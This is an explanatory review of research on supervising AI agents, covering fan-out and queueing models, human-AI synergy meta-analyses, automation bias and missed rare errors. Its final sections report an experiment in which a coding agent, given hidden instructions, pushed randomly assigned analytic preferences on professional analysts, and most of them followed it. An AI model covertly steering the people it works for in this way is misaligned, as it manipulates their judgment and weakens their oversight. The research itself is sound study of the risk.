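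Robotics researchers have long asked how many machines one person can supervise. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, measure a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long a person can ignore it before its performance becomes unacceptable. The number of robots that one person can run is called fan-out, and Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, relate it to how long a robot stays active and how long each interaction takes. For AI agents, the formula can be written as:

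fan-out = (time working alone + time per intervention) / time per intervention

If an agent works alone for 50 minutes and then needs 10 minutes of help, one person can run six agents. If the person takes 20 minutes because they have to recall what the client wanted, the number falls to 3.5.

*FleetScape* (2026) applies the formula to drones that needed a pilot's attention about every 263 seconds. Taking manual control took about 38 seconds, including 5 seconds to understand the situation. If every intervention took that long, a pilot could run about seven drones. The researchers tested fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

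Fan-out is an upper limit because it assumes that the agents take turns and the person is never idle. Suppose instead that the six agents ask for help at random times and need varying amounts of the person's time. In a standard queueing model, each request waits about 14 minutes, even though the person is idle almost a fifth of the time. The six agents get slightly less done than five agents that never had to wait.

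*Reverse to Advance* (2026) gives a similar warning about its own estimates. It calculates from measurements of a single robot on four tasks that ten robots would take up between 8.5% and 30.8% of an operator's time, but notes that these averages do not limit how many robots might call at once. In a study of unmanned aircraft, P. J. Mitchell (2008) lists delays besides queues, including the time a person needs to reorient and the time lost when they no longer know what is going on.

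The ceiling also varies by task. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood found diminishing returns beyond about eight simulated robots, but some tasks with large swarms show no plateau. A high fan-out can also be misleading, because an agent that never detects that it needs help, like the furniture agent, would score well and still produce a bad report.

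### Which question to answer first

Fan-out assumes that every interruption is unavoidable, but an agent that lacks a fact can sometimes find it in the records, which leaves the person free to help another agent. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person. In each period, an agent can search the records, do parts of its task that don't depend on the missing fact, or submit a question. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. The model assigns penalties to delays, searches, questions and answers.

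Wang and colleagues find that an agent with other work to do should often ask its question sooner, because the answer can arrive while it works, whereas searching for the answer itself would take time away from that work. In one example, giving an agent one extra unit of work raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. A firm that judged its agents by how rarely they ask would therefore misjudge them.

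Which question the person should answer first depends on what else is waiting. Suppose task A is urgent, but there is a 75% chance that the records contain its answer. For task B, which is less urgent, that chance is only 10%. If these are the only two tasks, the person should answer A first. If there is also a task C, which is even less urgent but which only the person can settle, the person should answer B first. Meanwhile, A's agent searches the records and will probably find the answer, leaving the person free for C. So no method that scores each question separately can always find the best order.

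Finding the exact best plan takes too much computation when there are many tasks. Wang and colleagues instead calculate a price of shared attention for each pair of tasks, which is the extra cost when the two tasks share a person instead of each having their own. For example, suppose the person is available half the time and two agents can do nothing until they get an answer. Delay costs 4 per period on one task and 1 on the other. The person answers the task with the higher delay cost first, so the other waits two extra periods on average, which makes the price 2. A central controller adds up these prices when it decides which agents should ask and which should keep searching.

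In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, this method cost an average of only 0.07% more than the best possible plan. Simple rules such as always asking did much worse. But pricing saved only 1.1% compared with a similar controller that ignored the prices. The saving grew to 12.1% in simulations with 48 tasks, so pricing matters mainly when one person serves many agents.

Wang and colleagues also had language models make purchasing decisions, with a script playing the person. When searches were expensive, pricing saved 11.2% on average if the person was available a quarter of the time, and nothing if the person was always available. The 11.2% average comes from only ten sets of tasks, and the saving varied widely across them.

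The agents in this model always know which fact they lack, and every answer they get is correct. They also never proceed on a guess.

### Sending every failure to an expert

Firms may prefer a simpler policy in which a person reviews every failure. *Diagnosis and Recovery in AI Workflows with Scarce Expert Capacity* (Zhou, Zhang and Peng, 2026) shows that this policy can work very badly. In the paper's model, an agent whose work fails a test can return to a saved stage and try again, or wait for an expert to say where the error probably is. The agent loses good work if it goes back too far and keeps the error if it doesn't go back far enough.

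The researchers simulated two experts handling jobs with deadlines. At the highest workload, diagnosing every job once would have taken 125% of the experts' time.

| Policy | Jobs finished on time | Net value per job |
|---|---|---|
| Never ask an expert | 87.6% | 0.543 |
| Ask about every failure, in order of arrival | 37.2% | 0.181 |
| Ask only when the advice seems worth the cost | 88.5% | 0.590 |

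Asking about every failure was much worse than having no experts. The selective policy finished only slightly more jobs than the agents did alone, so its gain came mostly from cheaper repairs. But at the lowest workload, where diagnosing every job would have taken half the experts' time, asking about every failure was slightly better than never asking.

Two assumptions make the compulsory policy look especially bad. The first is that the agents can fix most failures themselves, so much of the experts' work is unnecessary. The second is that a job stops while it waits for an expert, whereas Wang and colleagues' agents continue with other parts of the task. A firm whose agents rarely recover on their own would have more reason to ask an expert every time.

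Hiring another expert can reduce or increase the total amount of expert work. In one example, a job fails now and another will need advice later. With one expert, the first job should get advice immediately, before the second arrives, and the expert does two units of work. With two experts, the first job's agent can safely try a repair before asking for advice, because an expert will be free if the repair fails. The repair works half the time, so expected expert work falls to 1.5 units. In another example, three jobs need help at the start and two more arrive later. A second expert makes it worthwhile to request advice that the firm would otherwise have done without, and expert work rises from three units to five. The number of past requests is therefore a poor guide to how many experts a firm needs.

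Zhou and colleagues also tested their policy on records of AI repairs to 177 software defects. Compared with never asking for advice, the policy raised the share of jobs finished on time by 3.27 percentage points and net value by 1.85%, but the uncertainty range for net value included a loss. The queue was simulated, and language models with access to correct repairs wrote the advice, so the test did not measure how well human experts would do.

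The advice also has to be about as good as the controller expects. In the main simulation, experts identify the faulty stage 78% of the time. If they are right only 55% of the time and the controller still assumes 78%, the firm would do better without them. Software has tests that show whether a repair worked, but the accounting firm may not learn its report is wrong until the furniture maker reads it.

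## Experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

The economic and queueing models take the quality of a person's work as given. Experimenters can measure that quality by having people do a task alone, an AI do it alone, and the two do it together. Chess players made an early version of this comparison in public.

### Two amateurs and three computers

In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament that anyone could enter with any mix of people and computers. Several groups of strong grandmasters took part, each with more than one machine. Former world champion Garry Kasparov recalls in *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010) that teams of people and machines dominated even the strongest computers. Neither version of Hydra, a chess program running on 16 or 32 processors, reached the finals, according to ChessBase's *Scintillating chess in the PAL-CSS Freestyle tournament*.

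The winners were Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, amateurs from New Hampshire rated about 1,700 and 1,400. Grandmasters are usually rated at least 2,500. They describe their method in ChessBase's *PAL / CSS report from the dark horse's mouth* (2005). They used three ordinary home computers and usually picked no more than three candidate moves, either from their own experience or because the chess engines agreed on them. Each explored different lines, and they compared the promising ones across two engines. They had studied how each engine judged particular kinds of position, and they tried to look further ahead than the engines calculated. In one game against the grandmaster Vladimir Dobrov, they rejected the move that almost every engine ranked first, because they thought another would force his queen out of position.

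Cramton and Stephen knew much less about chess than their opponents, but a lot about when to trust which engine. They had also prepared thoroughly. Stephen had tested the opening of that game in hundreds of earlier games between engines. Their own account of one tournament isn't enough to separate the effects of method, preparation and luck.

Kenneth Regan's *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (University at Buffalo) later compared freestyle teams with computers playing alone. Regan used Stockfish 4, an engine from 2013, to grade games from the eight freestyle tournaments held between 2005 and 2008. The teams chose Stockfish's preferred move more often than the computers did, but their errors were not clearly smaller, whether he compared them with programs from the same years or also included programs from the next five. The comparison is rough, partly because some of the computers had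 more time per move. Still, the result fits what one would expect as engines improve, because a human partner then has fewer mistakes to correct and more chances to overrule a good move.

### Beating the person or beating both

A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but worse than the AI alone. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) therefore distinguishes augmentation, where the pair outperforms the person, from synergy, where it outperforms both the person and the AI. Augmentation is the relevant test for a hospital where the law requires a doctor to decide. A firm that is free to use a person, an AI or both needs synergy, because otherwise it could do at least as well with one of them alone.

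Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They expressed each result as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of scores), with a slight correction for small samples. This puts accuracy, error rates and quality ratings on one scale. If the standard deviation were 10 points, a g of −0.23 would mean that human-AI pairs averaged 2.3 points below the person or the AI alone, whichever did better.

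On average, people working with AI outperformed people alone by a g of 0.64, which is augmentation. They showed no synergy, meaning they did not outperform the better of the person or the AI working alone.

| Experiments | g against the better of the two alone | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating content | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
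| People better than the AI | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain on creation tasks could be due to chance, since it comes from only 34 results, but the difference between creation and decision tasks is statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that writing or drawing usually involves filling in some routine details, which an AI can do while the person supplies the idea. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and the person then made the final one.

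Whether working together helped depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. In one set of experiments that the meta-analysis describes, people used an AI that was right 73% of the time to spot fake hotel reviews and to identify birds. People alone judged 55% of the reviews correctly and the pairs 69%, which was less than the AI alone. People alone identified 81% of the birds correctly and the pairs 90%, more than either managed alone. Vaccaro and colleagues think that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. There may also be a simpler reason. When the person makes the final decision, the pair's result tends to start from the person's own level, which is a worse starting point when the AI is the stronger of the two.

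This is good news for a firm that wants a person to cover an AI's weakness, provided the person is better at the task. The researchers could compare scores afterwards, but the firm has to know in advance whether the person is better. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Vaccaro warns that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing systems work, and recommends randomised tests of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

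### What the older experiments left out

Most of the AI systems in these experiments were classifiers or other predictive tools, which could label a photograph or estimate a risk but not discuss a case or revise a draft. About 85% of the results came from decision tasks and only about 10% from creating content, which is a large part of what firms now use language models for. The average is therefore weak evidence of how a person would do with a current model on open-ended work.

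The people in the experiments also had little chance to learn how their AI behaved. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. The typical study had a single session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on whether an answer was right. Cramton and Stephen could not have learned their engines' habits under those conditions.

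Only ten of the papers included feedback. Synergy was somewhat higher with feedback (g = 0.12) than without it (g = −0.17), although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The difference was larger when the AI explained its answers. Pairs that also received feedback had a g of 0.30, while those that did not had a g of −0.31. Explanations may mainly make an AI more persuasive until people can find out how often it is wrong. But the 0.30 is based on 24 results, and no study randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast.

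An accountant gets feedback on an agent's reports when clients complain about bad ones. But a complaint may come months later, and clients may not notice every mistake.

### Radiologists who counted the same evidence twice

An experiment with professional radiologists shows in more detail how people use good advice badly. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) recruited 227 radiologists to diagnose past patients from chest X-rays. Some cases came with an AI's estimate of the probability of each disease, some with the patient's clinical history, some with both and some with neither. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, none of which the AI had. Because most of these diseases have no definitive test, the researchers scored each diagnosis by how closely it matched the combined opinion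 of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI, an image classifier from 2019, was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, but giving them its predictions did not improve their diagnoses on average. Very confident predictions helped, and uncertain ones did harm. Giving radiologists the clinical history did improve their diagnoses, which suggests that they can add something useful when they have information about the patient that the AI lacks. At the accounting firm, the owner's phone call about the vans is information of this kind.

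The radiologists moved their estimates towards the AI's predictions. Agarwal and colleagues found that two errors together best explained the results. The radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight compared with their own judgment. They also treated the two as independent, although both were based largely on the same X-ray.

An invented example shows why the second error does more damage. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of having a disease, and a radiologist then sees a shadow on the X-ray that raises the chance to 75%, or odds of 3 to 1. The AI bases its estimate on the same shadow and also reports 75%. Its report adds no new evidence, so the radiologist should stay at 75%. A radiologist who treats the report as independent evidence multiplies the odds by 3 again, to 9 to 1, or 90%. Giving the report only half that weight results in 84%, which is still too high. If the hospital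 treats patients above 80%, either mistake leads to a treatment that the evidence does not justify.

Agarwal and colleagues show mathematically that a radiologist who only underweights the AI's information would waste some of it but still do better than without the AI. Double counting can make the radiologist do worse than with no AI. In Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Moehring points out that a slightly weaker AI could therefore be a better partner if it uses information the person has not already seen.

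Unless training can correct these errors, Agarwal and colleagues recommend sending most cases either to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone, depending on the AI's prediction, and few to a radiologist who can see that prediction. This resembles escalation more than a review gate, and it also saves radiologists' time. It requires an AI whose stated confidence indicates well which cases it can handle.

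### Consultants and doctors with GPT-4

In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave office tasks to 758 management consultants, some of whom could use GPT-4. Their paper, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, is named after the uneven boundary between what the model could and couldn't do. Of 18 tasks inside that boundary, such as developing an idea for a new shoe, consultants with GPT-4 completed about 12% more than those without it. They also worked about 25% faster and produced work that graders rated about 40% better.

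Dell'Acqua and colleagues chose another task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, and the spreadsheet was misleading unless they also read the interview notes carefully. Those with GPT-4 were 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer than those without it. Consultants without the model usually solved the problem, so those with it could have covered for its weakness, but many did not. The experiment compared only consultants with and without the model, so it measured augmentation and could not test for synergy.

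*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which Goh and colleagues tested GPT-4 alone as well as with doctors. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases using their usual reference sources, either with or without GPT-4. The median scores for diagnostic reasoning were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Testing the model alone was not the trial's main aim, but the result suggests that doctors had good advice available and gained almost nothing from it.

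Both experiments used models that are now outdated. GPT-4 is several generations old, and consultants using a current model would probably find its limits in different places.

### Newer models, mostly the same gap

In more recent studies, people still do better with an AI than without one, but with little synergy. The largest collection is Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone's *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a meta-analysis that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. It covers only generative AI and hardly overlaps with the 2024 collection. As of October 2026, it held 1,955 results from 420 papers. Pairs again did better than people alone, by a g of 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35 (95% interval 0.18 to 0.52).

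Only 171 of the results, from 54 experiments, included a test of the AI alone, so the finding about synergy is based on far fewer results than the total. Leaving out experiments with unusual results reduces the shortfall to 0.20. Smaller experiments reported larger gains over people alone, which may mean that some with disappointing results were never published. The agents could also have misread papers, although a second AI system from another developer found no wrong figures in a sample of 30. Because *AutoAnalysis* accepts only peer-reviewed papers, it lags behind the newest models.

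Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) tested how doctors diagnose with help from GPT-5, a model now more than a year old, in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*. They asked 97 doctors, most of them kidney specialists, to name up to three possible diagnoses for difficult written cases. One group answered alone. The other answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise.

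| Who made the diagnosis | Correct diagnosis among the three |
|---|---|
| Doctors alone | 37.2% |
| Doctors with GPT-5 | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

The doctors closed about half the gap between their accuracy and GPT-5's. They corrected only 85 of the 178 answers that they had first got wrong and GPT-5 had got right. Of 69 answers that were right at first, one became wrong after a bad suggestion. These doctors therefore made far more errors by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice, much like the radiologists who gave the AI too little weight.

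The trial probably overstates how well the model performs, both alone and paired with doctors. Bentegeac and colleagues note that each case came with tidy information about a single diagnosis, which real patients do not provide, and that the doctors working alone had no reference sources. The doctors in the GPT-5 group also scored only 25.4% before they saw its suggestion, well below the other group. They may have put less effort into an answer they expected to revise, although the trial can't show whether they did.

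The way doctors and AI work together makes some difference. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Everett and colleagues that tested two collaborative workflows. Doctors scored 85% with one and 82% with the other, compared with 75% using conventional sources. The AI alone scored 90%.

At least one study is a clear exception to the pattern. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analysed 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with a language model. People alone got 55.5% right. The stronger model, GPT-4o, got 71% right alone, and people working with it did better than that. The weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, got 39% right alone, yet people working with it improved by an estimated 16 percentage points. They improved even on questions that the model could not answer alone, so they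 cannot simply have copied its answers.

Riedl and Weidmann applied the same analysis to an older experiment in which 1,621 people received an AI's advice and an explanation but couldn't reply. On every question where that AI was wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. The two experiments also used different tasks and models, so conversation may not fully explain the difference in results. If it is an important reason, a reviewer who can only approve or reject a finished report is in a worse position than one who can discuss it with the AI.

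Riedl and Weidmann also found that skill at working with the AI was partly separate from skill at answering the questions alone, with a correlation of 0.64 when they measured solo skill most precisely. People who were better at inferring what information the model had benefited more from using it, although they were no better at solving the problems alone. This fits the story of the chess amateurs, and a firm that gives the covering role to its best accountant may not be choosing the person who works best with the agent.

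### When the missing ability arrives

All these experiments compare a person with the AI available at a particular time. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) followed one ability across 20 models released between 2023 and 2026. Jaffe and Sherburn call it experimental research taste, meaning the ability to decide which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. People would naturally keep this sort of judgment for themselves while an AI writes the code.

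TasteVal consists of eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as choosing data to train a language model on. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts from organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and at least two attempted each problem. The expert described an experiment, an AI agent wrote and ran the code, and the expert read its report and decided what to try next. In the other runs, an AI model took the expert's place and worked with the same coding agent.

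Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one processor. The main measure was how quickly a model matched the best expert attempt. A model that reached in 20 hours what the expert reached in 40 would score 2. Some older models never got near the experts, so Jaffe and Sherburn estimated their scores by comparing them with other models. GPT-4, from 2023, scored 0.03. Claude Opus 5.5, the best model in the study, scored 2.3 (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average attempt cost $282 instead of $9,123. Since December 2025, the score of the leading models has doubled about every three months.

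A laboratory had good reason to give this step to a person in 2023, but by late 2026 that person may have been slowing the work down. In Jones and Tonetti's growth model, the tasks that stay with people become the weak links in the long run, and here that took about three years.

The lead may be smaller in ordinary research, where researchers often have to judge their own progress. The problems in TasteVal came with a quick and reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four problems, two models became roughly half as efficient, though with so few problems this could be chance. The quality of the models' final results, regardless of computing time, has also grown more slowly, doubling about every 15 months.

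The experts were still better at deciding whether a result meant anything. The best of them measured how much scores varied between identical runs, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

Other studies suggest that people are still better at choosing which problems to work on, which Jaffe and Sherburn did not test. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), models picked the better of two proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with the verdict of experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. The test somewhat favours people because it counts human preference as the right answer. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political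 scientist. The newest models designed better studies but mostly failed to come up with better questions.

So the step that needs a person seems to be moving from designing experiments to choosing questions. A firm that never retests its agent will keep people designing experiments, where they may no longer help, and leave them less time to choose questions. Experts may still be able to improve experimental designs by working with a model, but TasteVal did not test this.

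### Sharing a decision or dividing a job

TasteVal is unusual because it divides the work between the person and the AI. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 meta-analysis, the AI gave its input and a person then made the final decision, as the radiologists and kidney specialists did. In the furniture example, the agent handles the ledgers and the accountant tells it what the owner wants, rather than reviewing its work.

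Vaccaro and colleagues argue that synergy requires people to be better at some parts of a task, the AI to be better at others, and each part to go to whichever is better at it. Only three of their 106 experiments assigned separate parts in advance. These had an average g of 0.22, but the interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a loss or a large gain. *AutoAnalysis* has more evidence and finds both more augmentation and more synergy where people and AI divided the work. It presents this as an idea for future experiments to test, because it compared many features of the studies and those that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

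Most experiments also score each case separately, with nobody waiting, so they can't detect a growing queue or the focus mechanism, in which a person does one step better because the AI has taken over the others. Some do record how long people take. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage patients in five written cases. GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points but added about 119 seconds to each case, which would mean about an hour of extra work for a doctor who sees 30 patients a day.

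## Experiments on whether people catch AI errors and keep their own judgment

The kidney specialists in the GPT-5 trial lost more by rejecting good advice than by accepting bad advice. But GPT-5 was right about three times in four, so they had few chances to accept bad advice. An accountant who signs off on an agent's reports has to catch the ones that are wrong. Psychologists began studying how well people catch such errors long before language models existed, often using flight simulators.

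### Complacency and bias

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews research on complacency and automation bias. Automation bias means following a system's output despite contrary evidence, or failing to act because the system raised no alarm.

Parasuraman and Manzey found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, volunteers steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system handled engine faults and sometimes missed one. The volunteers caught about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and about four-fifths when it kept changing. Volunteers who only had to watch the engine did well in both conditions. An accountant who reads an agent's drafts between client calls has the kind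 of workload that produces complacency, and a consistently good agent makes few errors that would remind the accountant to stay alert.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested automation bias in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students flew a simulated aircraft whose gauges were always correct, and some of them also had a computer that usually warned them of problems. When the computer failed to warn of a problem, its users responded 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students who faced the same problems without the computer. The computer's users also often followed its wrong instructions, even though the gauges showed that the instructions were wrong.

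Parasuraman and Manzey report that complacency and automation bias affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, even in teams. Training can still reduce some errors. In a simulator study by Skitka and colleagues, people who were taught about automation bias followed fewer wrong instructions from the computer but missed just as many problems that it had not flagged. Adding a second crew member made no difference. People can resist a bad suggestion by comparing it with the gauges, but when a warning is missing, they have nothing to compare.

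Skilled people can even lose more accuracy than others when a computer helps them, because they start with more. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes a study in which 50 professionals read mammograms with and without computer help. The six most skilled readers missed more of the difficult cancers when they used the computer. With only six people, this is weak evidence.

### Errors that hardly ever occur

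Rare errors are also harder to find, even for someone who distrusts the machine. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed a much larger share of the tools when few images contained one. The last two columns of this table are based on the volunteers' miss rates.

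| Images that contain a tool | Miss rate | Tools found per 1,000 images | Tools missed per 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 465 | 35 |
| 10% | 16% | 84 | 16 |
| 1% | 30% | 7 | 3 |

In the earlier queueing example, the miss rate rose because the reviewer had less time for each item. Wolfe's volunteers set their own pace, but they stopped looking sooner when tools were rare, often in less time than they typically needed to find one.

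If people miss AI errors at the same rates, an agent's remaining errors become harder to catch when its error rate falls from 10% to 1%. In a thousand drafts, the reviewer would miss 3 of 10 errors instead of 16 of 100. The firm is still better off, but missed errors fall only about fivefold while total errors fall tenfold. The reviewer would also have to read a thousand drafts to find seven mistakes, which makes the review expensive and dull.

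Later experiments differ on how much of this is carelessness. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) let volunteers correct their last answer, and the effect of rarity largely disappeared, so many of the misses in that task were hasty key presses. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) used harder images and found that the effect remained when people could correct themselves. Their volunteers had become less willing to report a target.

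The volunteers knew they were looking for a tool, whereas an accountant reading a financial report may not know what kind of mistake the agent will make next. If developers fix the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will be subtle as well as rare.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

A reviewer may also decide that checking a good AI is not worth the effort. Dell'Acqua models this decision in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. In the model, people have less reason to stay attentive as the AI improves, so a better AI can make the combined result worse.

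Suppose, using invented numbers, that careful checking catches half of an AI's errors and that a worker will check only if this raises accuracy by at least 8 percentage points. If the AI is right 80% of the time, checking adds 10 points, so the worker checks and the pair reaches 90%. If the AI improves to 88%, checking would add only 6 points, so the worker stops and the pair falls to 88%. Huang and colleagues' model of delegation also produces this kind of reversal, in which a better AI leads to a worse combined result.

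Dell'Acqua tested the idea by hiring 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés. The recruiters had to judge applicants' mathematical ability, according to a description quoted in Collins (2024), *Human-AI collaboration*. The data came from an international test of adult skills, so Dell'Acqua could check each judgment against a real score. Some recruiters received an AI's recommendations, and Dell'Acqua randomly varied the AI's quality.

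Recruiters who used a better AI made worse judgments than those who used a weaker one. According to Big Think, the recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Those with the weaker AI were more alert and critical, and they got better at working with it.

This is stronger evidence than the simulator studies that a better system can leave a firm with worse decisions, because the recruiters were professionals and Dell'Acqua assigned the AI at random. That doesn't necessarily mean a firm should buy a worse AI. Collins asks in the title of the post whether the collaboration is "better when the human is asleep at the wheel". If an AI is more accurate than the recruiter, a recruiter who always follows it does as well as the AI alone, and one who half-heartedly overrules it may do worse. To find out,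 the firm would have to compare the recruiters' results with those of the AI alone, as in the experiments on synergy.

### Planting mistakes in the advice

Researchers can measure how well people catch errors by putting known errors into an AI's output. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms along with category ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the ratings were deliberately wrong.

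| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made no visible difference when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but were still wrong more than half the time. A firm that tested its reviewers only on correct suggestions would miss this difference.

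*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a more recent trial, in which 44 doctors received six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. All the doctors had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, which covered how to evaluate its output critically. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for doctors who received only sound advice.

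Both experiments compare wrong advice with right advice, so part of each difference comes from the right advice helping people. They also contain far more errors than a good AI would make in ordinary work. The research on rare targets suggests that doctors would miss a larger share of the AI's mistakes if these appeared in one case in a hundred instead of one in two.

Ma, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, studied mistakes that an AI agent made on its own. They watched 20 professionals with varying skill in data science think aloud while using the same agent on a hiring test from a large American company. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's work, but finished less. The study was small, and people chose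 how much to delegate, so it can't show that delegating caused the invalid work. The results do suggest that expertise helps partly because experts choose to spend time checking, which a firm would discourage if it measured its staff by volume.

### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

The tasks in all these experiments have right answers. The furniture report also contains choices without a right answer, such as how cautiously to value the unsold stock. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption about such choices, that the agent does the calculations and the expert still makes the decisions that matter. In October 2026, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested this assumption in *Who's Aligned to Whom?* with 50 professional analysts who estimate cause and effect from data.

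The analysts worked for a fictional farming cooperative that offered its members an advisory service. About 40% of the members had signed up. The board wanted to know whether to roll the service out with a subsidy or discontinue it. It considered the service worthwhile if productivity rose by about 3% to 4% as a result, but did not define productivity.

Each analyst used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. The analysis required four decisions, each with two defensible options. For each analyst and each decision, a virtual coin flip determined which option the agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat that preference as its own, raise it at the right point and make the strongest case that the data allowed. It was instructed not to lie, invent data or hide unfavourable results, and it could change its position if the evidence clearly went against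 it.

The analysts matched the coin flips 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agents had no influence. In *现实版“思想钢印”* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 gives the figure for each decision.

| Decision | The two options | Analysts who followed the agent |
|---|---|---|
| How to measure productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| How to weight the farms | Equally, or by how much they produce | 90% |
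| How to compare farms | By changes over time, or by levels after statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Which farms to assess | Those that enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

These four choices could determine the result, because each could move the estimate by several percentage points and the board's threshold was only 3% to 4%. For example, if the advisers mainly taught farmers to spend less on fertiliser, yield per hectare might hardly change while yield per unit of cost rose well above the threshold.

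Herdagdelen and colleagues mainly measured how much the coin flip changed analysts' choices. About 86% of analysts chose a given option when the agent favoured it, and about 14% chose it when the agent favoured the other. The difference is 72 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 60 to 83, and even 60 points would be a very large effect.

Many of the analysts probably had no opinion for the agent to change. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study, says that the agent stated its preference before the analyst took a side in 77% of the decisions. In 39% of the decisions, the analyst neither took a side nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option.

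But analysts often deferred to the agent even when they had already formed an opinion. In 38 cases, an analyst expressed a preference before the agent gave its recommendation. These analysts changed their minds 60% of the time when the agent disagreed and 6% of the time when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a plan. The agent objected to two parts of the plan, and the analyst accepted its recommendation in one short, misspelled sentence.

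IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report, adds that research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI did not reliably reduce the effect. But the experiment had only 50 participants, so it could easily have missed a moderate difference between groups. It rules out that expertise made these analysts immune, but expertise may still have helped somewhat.

### The final recommendation

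The agent also had a randomly assigned preference about the final recommendation, but its influence there was weaker. When it favoured a rollout, 54% of analysts recommended one, compared with 36% when it favoured discontinuing the service. Herdagdelen and colleagues put the effect at 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). If the agent's preference had no effect, a result at least this large would still occur by chance about 7% of the time, above the usual 5% cut-off. The agent may also have made analysts 23 percentage points more likely to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate, but that result is even less certain (p = 0.110).

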